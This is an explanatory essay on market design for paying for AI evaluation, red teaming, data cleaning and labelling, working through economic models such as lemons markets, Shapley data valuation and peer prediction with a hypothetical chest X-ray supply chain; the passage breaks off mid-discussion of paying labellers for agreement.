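# Market mechanisms for funding evaluation, red teaming and data cleaning in AI supply chains

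## What is traded, and why testing and cleaning are underpaid

An AI supply chain consists of the firms and people who provide the data, models and services that go into an AI product before it reaches its user. Few companies now build a whole system alone. A company that wants software to read X-rays will usually license a general model from one supplier, buy images from another, and hire people to label them. Online marketplaces already exist for datasets and trained models. Much of the value of these goods, however, comes from the supporting work of labelling, data cleaning, fine-tuning, benchmarking and red teaming (trying to make a model fail in order to help make it safe).

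How markets should pay for that work is an open question. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, treats it as a problem of designing a marketplace that rewards benchmarking, red teaming and fine-tuning as well as the data and models it lists. According to the survey, buyers may expect some stress testing before they pay for a model, yet red teaming is usually treated as a step that comes after the model. The work will also change as attackers and defenders become more capable, so a fee that buys an adequate test this year may not buy one next year. The survey grew out of blockchain research and catalogues decentralised marketplaces, but the question applies equally to marketplaces run by ordinary companies.

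### Who supplies what

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat the chain as a network of organisations. If one organisation provides inputs that materially enable another's AI work, the provider is upstream and the recipient is downstream. Starting from 36 large model providers, they ran automated searches of public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. Coverage is densest around the large model providers and omits private deals, so small labelling shops and freelance testers are probably underrepresented.

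The roles in the supply chain are fairly stable, though one company may fill several. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data providers, which collect or license raw material, from intermediaries, which label it, process it or fine-tune models on it. Model providers train the general models. A downstream firm adapts a general model or builds on it, and the company that made the model is its upstream developer. Users are at the end of the chain and often can see little of what is behind the product.

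This division of labour is recent. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, write that early machine learning was done within single organisations, often by a single researcher. Free datasets and paid labelling services such as Mechanical Turk moved data work outside the organisation, and general-purpose models then made it cheap to build on someone else's training.

In a hypothetical supply chain, a group of hospitals offers 50,000 chest X-rays on an online marketplace. Contract labellers have marked each image for signs of pneumonia. A small software firm buys the dataset, fine-tunes an upstream developer's general image model on it, and lists the resulting diagnostic model on the same marketplace. Clinics pay for each scan the model analyses.

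| Supporting work | What it delivers | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | An answer attached to each item | "Pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for every image |
| Data cleaning | A dataset with fewer errors, duplicates and irrelevant items | Corrected labels; no patient counted twice |
| Fine-tuning | A general model with further training for a narrower task | The diagnostic model itself |
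| Benchmarking | A score on a fixed set of tasks, comparable across models | The share of pneumonia cases the model catches on a holdout, a set of secret test scans |
| Red teaming | A list of ways in which the model fails | Scans from an unfamiliar machine on which it misses obvious disease |

Labelling, cleaning and fine-tuning change the dataset or model being sold, while benchmarking and red teaming only produce information about it, which is harder to sell.

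### Quality the buyer cannot see

The hospitals know how carefully their labellers worked, but the software firm does not. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how this kind of gap in knowledge can affect a market, using the example of used cars (a "lemon" is a bad car).

Suppose buyers can't see an item's quality, x, which is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A seller values an item at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every sale could leave both better off. At a price of 2, all the sellers are willing to sell, but average quality is 1, which is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so nobody will buy. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better items withdraw. At any positive price p, only items of quality p or lower are for sale, so average quality is p/2. That is worth 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than p, so no trade takes place. If everyone could see quality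 and buyers had enough money, every item would be sold, for an average gain of 0.5.

Medical imaging offers a clear case of hidden quality. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019), a radiologist reviewed around 700 images from two large public collections. In one of them, ChestXray14, the labels' positive predictive value (the share of images with a given label that really show the condition) was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the documentation stated, so a buyer who relied on the documentation would have overpaid.

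Buyers may not even know that they should be suspicious. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, by Gibson, White and colleagues, examined two health datasets from the data-sharing site Kaggle, one on stroke and one on diabetes. The site gave users almost no information about where the data came from or whether it described real patients, yet 125 peer-reviewed studies had used it, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where the lead author works. Doctors probably used three of the resulting models in clinical practice, The Medical Republic reported in *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Because the datasets are public downloads, this episode cannot show whether prices collapse. But it suggests that many real users of data are less wary than Akerlof's buyers, who at least know that there are lemons on the market and bid accordingly.

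Better documentation would help, but little of it exists. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a documentation standard, scored four well-known medical-image datasets against its own criteria. They averaged 29% overall and 8% on provenance. The datasets were not built to meet that standard, so the scores reflect how much a buyer can find out about them, not the quality of the images.

If the hospitals pay a second radiologist to check every label, but buyers cannot see that they did, their dataset sells for the same price as a carelessly labelled one. As Akerlof put it, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers, whose average quality has risen slightly. He also saw an opportunity for people who can recognise and guarantee quality. They can earn up to the difference between what the buyer would pay and what the seller would accept, which is half of x in his example. That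 difference caps what an inspector of datasets could charge.

### Findings that lose their price

Suppose an independent tester discovers that the diagnostic model relies on a mark that one hospital stamps on the films of its sickest patients. She offers to sell the finding to the software firm. The firm wants to know what she found before agreeing on a price, but once she has explained it, the firm has no need to pay. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a fundamental paradox in the demand for information. The buyer doesn't know what the information is worth until he has it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost".

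The same thing happens to datasets on real marketplaces, where sellers commonly offer a sample so that buyers can judge the whole. Allen and colleagues point out that used cars are different, because learning that a car runs well is no use to someone who doesn't buy it. A sample of 500 labelled X-rays is useful to anyone training a model, even if they never buy the other 49,500.

Ownership rights are an obvious remedy, but Arrow thought they were only a partial one, since using information productively tends to reveal it. Rights to data are even harder to enforce, because a buyer can alter a dataset, or mix parts of it with other data, and resell the result. Deciding whether two datasets are substantially the same is much harder than deciding whether two recordings are the same song. Where rights are weak, Arrow expected buyers to base their price on the average value of that kind of information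 in their past experience. Buyers then pay too little for serious findings and too much for trivial ones, which is another form of the lemons problem.

She also runs the risk of finding nothing. The firm could take on that risk by paying for her time, much as military buyers in Arrow's day paid suppliers their costs plus a fee. But this insurance weakens her incentive to succeed, because the firm cannot easily tell bad luck from a half-hearted search.

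### Benefits to those who did not pay

Some flaws sit further upstream. Suppose the fault is in the general image model, forty firms have built products on it, and each would lose $5,000 from the fault. A test that would find it costs $30,000. Together the firms stand to save $200,000, but no single firm gains by commissioning the test, and each does best if another pays. They may also be unable to split the cost, because the software firm may not know who the other thirty-nine are. Hopkins and colleagues observe that a flaw upstream can affect countless products downstream, but that a firm in the chain typically knows its direct suppliers and has only a partial view beyond them.

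Arrow's example was a metal that elaborate tests show to be heat-resistant. Everyone who later uses the metal for that property benefits from the tests, as does an inventor who is encouraged by the result to examine chemically related metals. Patent law would need to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" to collect from all of them. Once a finding exists, the best price for society is close to zero, because telling one more firm costs almost nothing, but at a price of zero nobody has a commercial reason to look. Charging for the finding restores that reason but leaves some firms ignorant, and no pricing rule removes this dilemma. When the finding is a flaw in a diagnostic model, patients bear the consequences of that ignorance.

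Those patients are missing from the software firm's calculation as well. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, write the value of an AI investment to a firm as

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X),

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how much the return might vary, and λ is the firm's aversion to risk. E(X) covers the firm's own returns. A missed pneumonia that costs the firm neither a customer nor a lawsuit does not enter the formula, and so gives the firm no reason to pay for the test that would have caught it.

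### Services whose quality stays hidden

Buyers eventually learn the quality of most things they buy. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts clothes, which a shopper can inspect before buying, with wine, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. The buyer of a credence good may never learn its quality. In car repair, the standard example, the mechanic knows what the car needed, but the owner knows only that it runs again.

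*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways in which an expert can exploit this, all of which apply to red teaming. Undertreatment is doing less work than the customer needs, such as running an afternoon of automated checks on the diagnostic model when it needed weeks of work by radiologists. Overtreatment is doing more than the customer needs, such as examining a model at length when a simple check would have been enough. Overcharging is billing for work that nobody did. The customer's position is weakest when the testers report no serious failures, because the customer can't tell whether the model is safe or the testers didn't search hard enough.

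There is some evidence that experts do take advantage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a physician's relative. Doctors' families may differ from other people in their health or attitudes to surgery, so exploitation may not explain all of the difference, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

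Dulleck and Kerschbamer's more hopeful result is that ordinary competition can keep experts honest under three conditions. Customers must be alike, and diagnosis and treatment must go together, so that the customer stays with one expert. The third condition is that either the customer can verify which service the expert performed, or the law makes the expert liable for an inadequate one. Red teaming fits these conditions badly. A log of the tests can make part of the service verifiable, but liability is hard to enforce when a rare failure surfaces years later. The failure is also hard to trace to its source, because a fine-tuned model mixes its suppliers' contributions, which Hopkins and colleagues compare to a blended soup. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model also excludes cases where nobody can observe how hard the expert worked on the diagnosis, which is the whole service in red teaming.

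### Effort that moves to whatever is measured

One response to all this is to find something countable and pay for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why that can make matters worse. A worker in their model divides effort among several tasks. Write t for the list of efforts, C(t) for what they cost the worker, and μ(t) for what the employer's measurements show on average. Pay consists of a fixed sum β plus a rate α for each measured result. The value of the job to the worker is then

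αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½·r·αᵀΣα,

which is expected pay, less the cost of effort, less a charge for risk. That charge rises with the worker's aversion to risk, r, and with the noise in the measurements, Σ.

The worker chooses t to make this as large as possible. If the cost depends only on total effort, a higher rate for one task draws attention away from the others. An employer who pays a fixed sum for each X-ray labelled can count the images but cannot see how long the labeller spent on a doubtful shadow. The rate therefore rewards only speed, and the labeller guesses at the doubtful shadows. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a worker will make some effort without a bonus, the best contract may set α to zero and pay a flat wage, even when good measures of part of the work exist. They also suggest dividing the jobs differently, giving the easily measured tasks to one person on strong incentives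 and the rest to another on weak ones. The hospitals could pay by the image for clear-cut scans and employ a salaried radiologist for the doubtful ones.

In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A developer that trains a model on the questions of a published benchmark does much the same thing. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), who built a simulation to study such effects, note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that benchmark scores distort what they were meant to track once developers optimise for them.

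### Where evaluation sits

These obstacles affect some kinds of supporting work more than others. Data labelling, for example, attracts a lot of money. Meta paid nearly $15 billion in 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, according to Allen and colleagues. A large developer that orders labels for its own training can inspect them, keep them secret and get the whole benefit, so hidden quality and spillovers are much smaller problems for it than for strangers trading on a marketplace.

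Evaluation is at the other extreme and does not really fit the picture of goods flowing downstream. A dataset passes from the hospitals to the software firm, and a model passes from the firm to the clinic, but a benchmark score does not follow that route. Cen and colleagues describe evaluation firms as surrounding the model providers, and Dave and colleagues call evaluation "orthogonal" to the supply chain, a shared measuring system that everybody consults. The software firm uses the score to see whether its model has improved, the clinic to choose between products, an investor to decide where to put money, and a regulator to decide whether to step in. All of them can read it on a public leaderboard without paying for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists similar uses for independent testing, including checking developers' claims and guiding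 procurement.

The developer has the most obvious reason to pay for evaluation, but it is interested in only some kinds. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which combines interviews with a review of published evaluations, found that developers' own reporting scored close to zero on environmental, privacy and labour questions. An interviewee from a for-profit company said developers were reluctant to draw attention to risks, and academics and nonprofits did much of the work instead. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that governments should fund evaluation as a public good, as they fund standards laboratories, and that market rates may underpay expert evaluators relative to their value to society. The theory predicts a shortfall but does not give its size. Some evaluations are not public goods. A confidential red-team report on the X-ray model, for example, can have a paying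 customer, most likely the firm that made the model, though that firm may prefer a lenient tester.

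## Paying for data and data cleaning by the improvement they bring

A buyer who cannot tell whether a dataset was carefully prepared can still measure how it affects a model's performance. Suppose the software firm keeps a validation set of 400 chest X-rays whose diagnoses it trusts. The marketplace trains the diagnostic model once without the hospitals' data and once with it, scores both versions on the validation set, and charges the firm according to how much the score improves. This way, nobody has to check the hospitals' 50,000 labels or trust the hospitals' claims about them.

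*Marketplace for AI Models* (Kumar, Finley and colleagues, 2020) sketches a basic version. A customer brings a validation set and an accuracy threshold, and the sale goes ahead only if the developer's model reaches the threshold. In the paper's medical example, a new cancer hospital wants a model suited to its own patients. Established cancer centres have plenty of data, but on different populations, so the marketplace uses the new hospital's small validation set to choose which records to collect. The same dataset may therefore be valuable to one clinic and useless to another.

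### Dividing the gain among contributors

Paying by improvement becomes difficult when several people contribute to one model. Suppose the hospitals' X-rays, with their original labels, would give the firm a model worth $60,000. A data cleaner offers a list of corrected labels, which is worth nothing without the X-rays. With both, the model is worth $80,000.

One way to pay is by leave-one-out value, the loss in value when a single contribution is missing. Write V(S) for the value of a model trained on a set of contributions S, and D for the full set. Contributor i then receives

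φᵢ = V(D) − V(D∖{i}).

Without the hospitals there is no model, so they receive $80,000. Without the cleaner the model is worth $60,000, so she receives $20,000. The payments total $100,000 for a model worth $80,000, because leave-one-out pays both of them in full for the $20,000 that they can only produce together. When contributions overlap, the rule pays too little. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) gives an example in which two sellers offer identical data. Removing either seller changes nothing, so leave-one-out pays both of them zero, however useful the data are.

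The Shapley value avoids both errors by averaging a contributor's marginal contribution over every order in which the n contributors could have joined:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ D∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ].

With two contributors there are only two orders (amounts in thousands of dollars):

| Order of joining | Hospitals add | Cleaner adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals first | 60 | 20 |
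| Cleaner first | 80 | 0 |
| Average, which is the payment | 70 | 10 |

The payments now add up to 80. Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. Payments must add up to the total, equal contributors must receive equal pay, and a contributor who never adds anything must receive nothing. Finally, if the score is the sum of two scores, each contributor's payment must be the sum of their payments for those two scores.

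These conditions leave out the cost of the work. Suppose the corrections cost the cleaner $15,000 to make and raise the model's value by $20,000. The work is worth doing, but the Shapley rule pays her only $10,000, so she will turn the job down. Leave-one-out pays her enough, but somebody else has to cover the $20,000 shortfall. If the hospitals will sell their raw data for $60,000 or less, the firm does better to buy the data first and then hire the cleaner separately for between $15,000 and $20,000.

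### A marketplace that sells accuracy

Neither rule determines how much the firm should pay in total, and if it pays the whole $80,000, it gains nothing from the purchase. Agarwal and colleagues designed a marketplace that sets the price as well as how it is divided. They assume that a buyer doesn't know which datasets will help but knows what better predictions are worth to it. For instance, a logistics company might bid $1,000 for each percentage point of improvement in its demand forecasts.

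The marketplace sets a price per point before it sees the bid. A buyer who bids at least that price gets predictions from a model trained on all the data at full quality. If the bid is lower, the marketplace adds random noise to the data or blanks out part of it, and it degrades the data more for lower bids. The buyer receives only the model's predictions, never the datasets. This avoids the paradox Arrow described, because the buyer can find out how useful the data are without acquiring them.

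What the buyer pays depends on what lower bids would have bought. If G(z) is the gain in accuracy that a bid of z produces, a buyer who bids b pays

b·G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz,

a formula that Agarwal and colleagues take from Roger Myerson's work on auctions. Suppose the price is $1,000 a point, and the gain rises steadily from nothing at a bid of zero to 10 points at a bid of $1,000, where it stops. A point is worth $1,500 to the software firm, and it bids that amount. The first term is then $15,000 and the second $10,000, so the firm pays $5,000 for an improvement worth $15,000. Had it pretended that a point was worth only $500, it would have paid $1,250 and received 5 points, worth $7,500. The honest bid leaves it $10,000 better off, the low bid only $6,250. Agarwal and colleagues prove that honest bidding is always best as long as a higher bid never leads to worse predictions.

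After each sale, the marketplace calculates what other prices would have earned from that buyer, and becomes more likely to choose the better ones next time. Over many buyers, its average revenue approaches what the best fixed price would have earned. But one price covers all the data on sale. If one dataset helps only with X-rays and another only with demand forecasts, separate prices could earn more.

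The marketplace then divides the revenue by estimated Shapley value, which gives sellers a reason to copy their data. Two sellers with identical data each get half. If one of them lists a second copy under another name, the revenue is split equally among three listings and she gets two thirds, although the copy adds nothing for the buyer. To discourage this, Agarwal and colleagues multiply each share by exp(−λs), where s is the dataset's total similarity to all the others on sale and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, each seller starts with ½·e⁻¹, about 18% of the revenue. If one seller adds a copy, her two listings together earn ⅔·e⁻², about 9%, so she is better off not copying.

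The penalty also hurts honest sellers. Here the honest seller's share of the revenue falls from 18% to 4.5% because his rival copied data, and a malicious seller who got hold of a competitor's data could wipe out his earnings by uploading it repeatedly. Most of the revenue goes to no seller, about 63% before the copying and 86% after. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out all the revenue and resist copying. The proof doesn't apply to a marketplace that checks its sellers' identities, but under this penalty two hospitals that simply have similar scans would still be paid less.

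The model also treats the quality of each seller's data as fixed, which leaves no role for someone who cleans data. *Data Market Platforms*, a 2020 paper on market design, describes arbitrageurs who could fill that role by buying datasets, transforming them into a form that buyers want, and reselling them. The resale margin pays for the cleaning without a formula to set the payment, but only if the next buyer can tell that the data have improved.

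### Estimating the Shapley value

An exact calculation requires a trained model for every possible group of contributors, and twenty hospitals can form more than a million groups. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, made the calculation practical for small models by sampling. Their procedure puts the contributors in a random order, adds them one at a time and records how much each improves the model. Once the model scores close to one trained on the full dataset, the procedure counts the remaining gains as zero and starts again with a new order. Each contributor's estimated value is its average gain over many orders. A faster variant makes a single pass through the data instead of training each model to completion.

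The resulting values are useful for finding bad data. Ghorbani and Zou inspected three datasets with deliberately wrong labels, starting with the lowest-valued items. They found the errors sooner than with leave-one-out values, which did about as well as random checking on two of the three models. They also trained a classifier of skin lesions on 1,155 images from a Google search. When they dropped the images with negative values and gave more weight to the most valuable of the rest, accuracy on 400 expert-labelled images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%.

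The values are a more doubtful basis for pay. Ghorbani and Zou valued data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value. Older people are more likely to develop the disease, but the Nottingham data showed no significant age difference between patients with and without a diagnosis. The records may have been accurate, but a rule that paid strictly by value would make the centre pay because its patients were unusual. Ghorbani and Zou write that they do not propose paying people exactly by these values.

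An item's value also depends on which other items happen to be in the dataset. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) reduces this effect by averaging the item's value over many datasets of the same size drawn from the same source.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, removed the need for retraining. A model learns in many small steps, and at each step a training item z pushes the model's parameters w in some direction. If the same push also reduces the error on a validation item v, z earns credit. Over the whole run, its approximate value is

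φ_z ≈ Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, v) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z),

where ℓ is the model's error, ∇ℓ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, ηₜ is the size of step t, and the sum covers the steps that used z. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this approximation was usually within 10% of the true effect of a single step. With enough memory, the calculation adds almost nothing to the cost of ordinary training. One limitation, according to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), is that the validation data must be available before training starts. The software firm could meet that condition, but it could not reprice the data later for a different group of patients.

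### Choices that decide who gets paid

The Shapley formula gives a single answer only after somebody has defined V for every group of contributors, including groups whose work nobody would use on its own to train a model. Suppose the marketplace reasonably decides that a model trained on uncorrected labels is worth nothing because no clinic would accept it. The finished product is still worth $80,000, but the hospitals and the cleaner now receive $40,000 each, which moves $30,000 from the hospitals to the cleaner.

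*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) shows that real valuations contain many such decisions. Some statistical methods cannot run on very small datasets, so the analyst must choose a score for small groups. One widely available software package skips groups of fewer than five items by default, whatever the task. The paper also describes procedures that need little computation to search through reasonable definitions of V for the one that most favours a chosen set of contributors. A marketplace could use them to favour a large hospital without falsifying anything. It would have much less room to do so if it had to publish its definition of V before the data arrived.

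### Valuing data for large language models

Language models train on text from so many sources that retraining a model without each one to measure its contribution is impractical. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that even approximate versions of this leave-one-out testing need hundreds of retraining runs. Researchers therefore use attribution methods to estimate which training examples influenced a model's behaviour, working from the trained model or a single training run. These methods are getting faster. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution, runs 3.2 times faster on average than the fastest earlier libraries.

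Accuracy is the bigger obstacle to using data attribution methods to set payments. Jiao and colleagues compared how well these methods choose training data, filter out toxic examples and trace facts to their sources. No method was best at all three tasks, and simpler techniques that involve no attribution sometimes did as well or better.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that two data attribution methods did much worse when many documents stated the same fact. They taught a language model made-up facts, so that they knew exactly which documents each fact came from. When a single document stated each fact, TRAK, a well-known attribution method, ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, it recovered fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to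 45%. This weakness matters for a data market because documents from many sellers would overlap.

Simple keyword matching did well in the same tests, largely because the made-up facts contained distinctive words. It would be a poor way to set prices, since it measures resemblance to a question and sellers could earn more by stuffing documents with likely keywords. Standard methods give almost no weight to words that the model already predicts with confidence, even when those words state the fact in question, and then average over the whole document. Yu and colleagues partly remedied this by correcting the weights and counting only the highest-scoring words, which raised the share of documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points. The test was artificial, but the weighting correction also helped on a second, independent test.

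Even a perfect record of past influence would be only a partial guide to which data to buy next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that influenced a model most in the past need not be the ones it should see next. Paying for past contribution may therefore be fair to the seller, but the buyer may learn little from it about whether to order more.

### Paying for cleaning

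Cleaning deserves separate treatment because so much data needs it. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten well-known test sets. Labels on medical images appear to be worse. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts each reviewed 120 images from each of two large public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. The sample contained equal numbers from six categories, so this result is not an error rate for the collections as a whole. The experts also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. The next section discusses how to pay for labels when there is no agreed answer.

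Few buyers can afford to have an expert recheck everything, so much of a cleaner's skill is in choosing what to check first. *ActiveClean* (2016) selects 50 records at a time, updates the model once an analyst has repaired them, and uses the new model to select the next 50. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) ranks images by how likely the label is to be wrong and how hard the image is to label. In realistic conditions, this corrected labels up to four times as effectively as choosing images at random. Language models can also help find wrong labels. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, a 2026 study of chest CT scans, used one to compare labels with the radiologists' written reports, though a mismatch may come from an error in the language model's output rather than in the label.

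*DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022), a set of public contests about data, includes a debugging challenge that tests how well entrants choose which training items to inspect first. Entrants receive a training set with some wrong labels and a smaller set with correct ones, and submit an order for inspecting the training items. The organisers correct the items in that order, retrain a classifier after each correction and test it on hidden data. The score is the percentage of items they must inspect before the classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy it would have with clean data, so lower is better. Random order scored 51.75, while DataScope, a fast approximation of the Shapley value, scored 15.54.

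Such a score is easy to convert into money. If the same percentages held for 50,000 X-rays, DataScope's order would require 7,770 inspections and a random order 25,875. At $2 an inspection, DataScope's order would save about $36,000, which is the most the firm should pay for it. The organisers can compute the score because they know every correct label, having planted many of the errors themselves. A real buyer would have to pay experts to label a random sample correctly, then score the cleaners on that sample.

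Paying for higher accuracy instead would not necessarily get the data cleaned. An earlier contest, which Mazumder and colleagues describe as the forerunner of DataPerf, fixed the model and asked entrants to improve a set of handwritten Roman numerals. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. The organisers had expected entrants to find and correct wrong labels, but the best results came from selecting images and generating altered copies of them. That is fine for a buyer who only wants a better classifier, but a buyer who intends to resell the dataset, or to test other models on it, needs correct labels.

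### When the validation set becomes the target

Paying for improvement on a validation set also rewards sellers for fitting that particular set, which they can do without seeing the scans. With 400 scans and an accuracy of around 80%, chance alone moves the score by about 2 percentage points either way. If a seller submits 20 meaningless variations of a dataset and each one shifts the score by that much at random, the best of them will appear to add about 3.7 points. At $1,000 a point, the firm would pay $3,700 for no real improvement. It can guard against this by limiting the number of attempts and basing the payment on a separate holdout that it uses only once.

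Secrecy does not help if the validation labels are wrong. Suppose the firm's own scans came from a hospital that routinely labels a harmless shadow as pneumonia, and the training data contain the same mistake. A cleaner who corrects the training labels will lower the model's score, so her work will count as damage under the payment rule. Before it pays anyone by results, the firm should therefore have its validation set checked by someone whose fee does not depend on the score.

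### Errors left in or planted

Paying people to remove errors gives them a reason to create errors. If the fee is $2 per corrected label, a labeller who also works as a cleaner could plant 1,000 mistakes and collect $2,000 for correcting them.

Formulas based on model performance make this scheme less crude but do not prevent it. Suppose the hospitals could deliver clean data worth $80,000 from the start, but leave the errors in for a company they secretly own to remove. Leave-one-out pays the hospitals and the company $100,000 in total. The Shapley rule pays them $80,000, the same as for clean data, as long as nobody else contributes. But if the model also needs data from a rival hospital group, and is worth nothing unless every contributor takes part, the hospitals can gain under the Shapley rule by posing as two contributors, as in the copying problem. Their share rises from half of the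 $80,000, or $40,000, to two thirds, or about $53,000.

These are predictions from the arithmetic, not documented cases of fraud. The obvious precaution is to have an outsider estimate the error rate before the sale, and to deduct the expected cost of cleaning from the seller's price. The hospitals then pay for their own mistakes, so they gain nothing by leaving them in. The cleaner must also be independent of the seller, which is hard to check in an anonymous marketplace.

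### The verification trap

In the markets discussed so far, the buyer knows less than the seller about quality, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. In *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, He, Yang and Zhao (2026) argue that the reverse is true for the data behind large AI models. A large developer can train small models on a sample and predict what the full dataset is worth. The data's owner usually lacks the computers and expertise to do the same, and has only a rough idea of the data's quality.

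Suppose half of all datasets are worth $100,000 to the developer and half $40,000, and each costs its owner $20,000 to prepare. In the simplest version of the model, the developer makes one final offer to a single seller. It offers $20,000 whatever the quality, because a higher offer for good data would reveal that the data are good. The seller accepts because the offer covers the cost, and the developer keeps the entire surplus, which averages $50,000. He et al. call this the verification trap.

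Sellers who set their own prices do better, but still not well. Suppose each seller has a private guess about the quality of their data that is right 80% of the time, and charges what the data are worth on average given that guess. Sellers who think their data are good then ask for $88,000, and those who think their data are bad ask for $52,000. One dataset in ten is good but priced at $52,000, and the developer gains $48,000 on each of those it buys. Among 50 sellers, about five will offer such bargains, and only the developer can tell which they are. He et al. warn that this can discourage people from producing data in the long run.

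The model's basic version assumes that the buyer judges quality perfectly, although the result still holds when testing costs money. The model fits a large developer much better than a small software firm. Another DataPerf task puts buyers in the small firm's position. They see five sample items from each seller, some summary statistics and a price list, and must divide a fixed budget. In each of the five simulated markets, spreading the money evenly over all the sellers beat spending it all on one. Spreading it evenly is a sensible policy for a buyer who can't tell good data from bad.

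He and colleagues suggest independent certification of data quality, which would narrow the gap between what sellers and buyers know. A marketplace could also narrow this gap by running the training comparisons itself and showing sellers the results. Isolated hardware of the kind Allen and colleagues describe could keep the hospitals' scans and the firm's validation set secret during the test. Sellers who underrate their own data have the most to gain from such a test, but they may not order one if the marketplace leaves that choice to them.

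## Paying labellers when the right answer is unknown

Payment by measured improvement, including Shapley payment, works only if the buyer has a validation set with labels it trusts. Somebody has to produce those labels, often with no agreed answer to check them against. Even experts sometimes read the same chest X-ray differently, and people who compare two chatbot answers may disagree because they have different preferences. The buyer still needs a way to reward careful judgement over guessing.

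### The usual methods

Suppose 100 labellers each read 500 of the hospitals' 50,000 chest X-rays, and 90% of the scans are normal. A labeller paid by the hour can study a doubtful shadow for as long as she likes, but she is also paid if she leaves the scan open and does no work, so the buyer is tempted to monitor her computer.

Labellers who are paid per image earn money fastest by marking every scan "normal", which takes no skill and is right 90% of the time. A careful labeller who misreads one scan in ten has the same overall accuracy, even though she finds most of the pneumonia cases that this shortcut misses.

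Hidden test items, which are scans with known answers mixed in among the ordinary ones, can expose the lazy labeller who marks every scan normal, but only if the buyer chooses them well. Suppose each labeller gets ten. If nine are normal, in line with the scans as a whole, the lazy labeller scores nine, the same as the careful labeller's average. If five show pneumonia, the lazy labeller scores only five, while the careful one still averages nine. Bad luck will put the careful labeller below eight about 7% of the time, so dismissing people over a single batch would be harsh.

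Labellers can also learn to spot the tests. If each ordinary scan goes to one person and everybody gets the same ten tests, two labellers can identify the tests by checking which scans they both received. Giving each labeller different tests would require 1,000 scans with trusted answers, which would cost $10,000 if a radiologist charged $10 per scan. The tests also tend to be clear-cut cases because experts must agree on the answers, so a labeller can pass them while guessing on the hard scans. Screening people before the job starts is even less effective. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, note that people may do their best to qualify and then put in less effort.

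The other common check is review by a second worker. A reviewer who sees the first label and earns a fixed fee per image can approve everything. If she earns a bonus for each error she finds, she has a reason to dispute every doubtful label. Having two people read the scan separately and comparing their answers is safer, but then the buyer must decide how to pay for agreement.

### Paying for agreement

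Peer prediction means paying people according to how their reports relate to other people's reports. The simplest version pays both labellers whenever they agree. Two careful labellers who each read 90% of scans correctly, and make their mistakes independently, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Two labellers who always say "normal" agree every time, so they earn more for doing nothing.

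Paying labellers simply for agreeing with each other also discourages honest ones from reporting rare findings. If 10% of scans show pneumonia and labellers are right 90% of the time, a careful labeller will correctly mark nine out of every 100 scans as pneumonia and wrongly mark another nine. When she sees pneumonia, she therefore has an even chance of being right, and her colleague has an even chance of agreeing, so she expects the same pay whichever answer she gives. If only 5% of scans showed pneumonia, her colleague would agree just 36% of the time, and she would expect to earn more by reporting no pneumonia.

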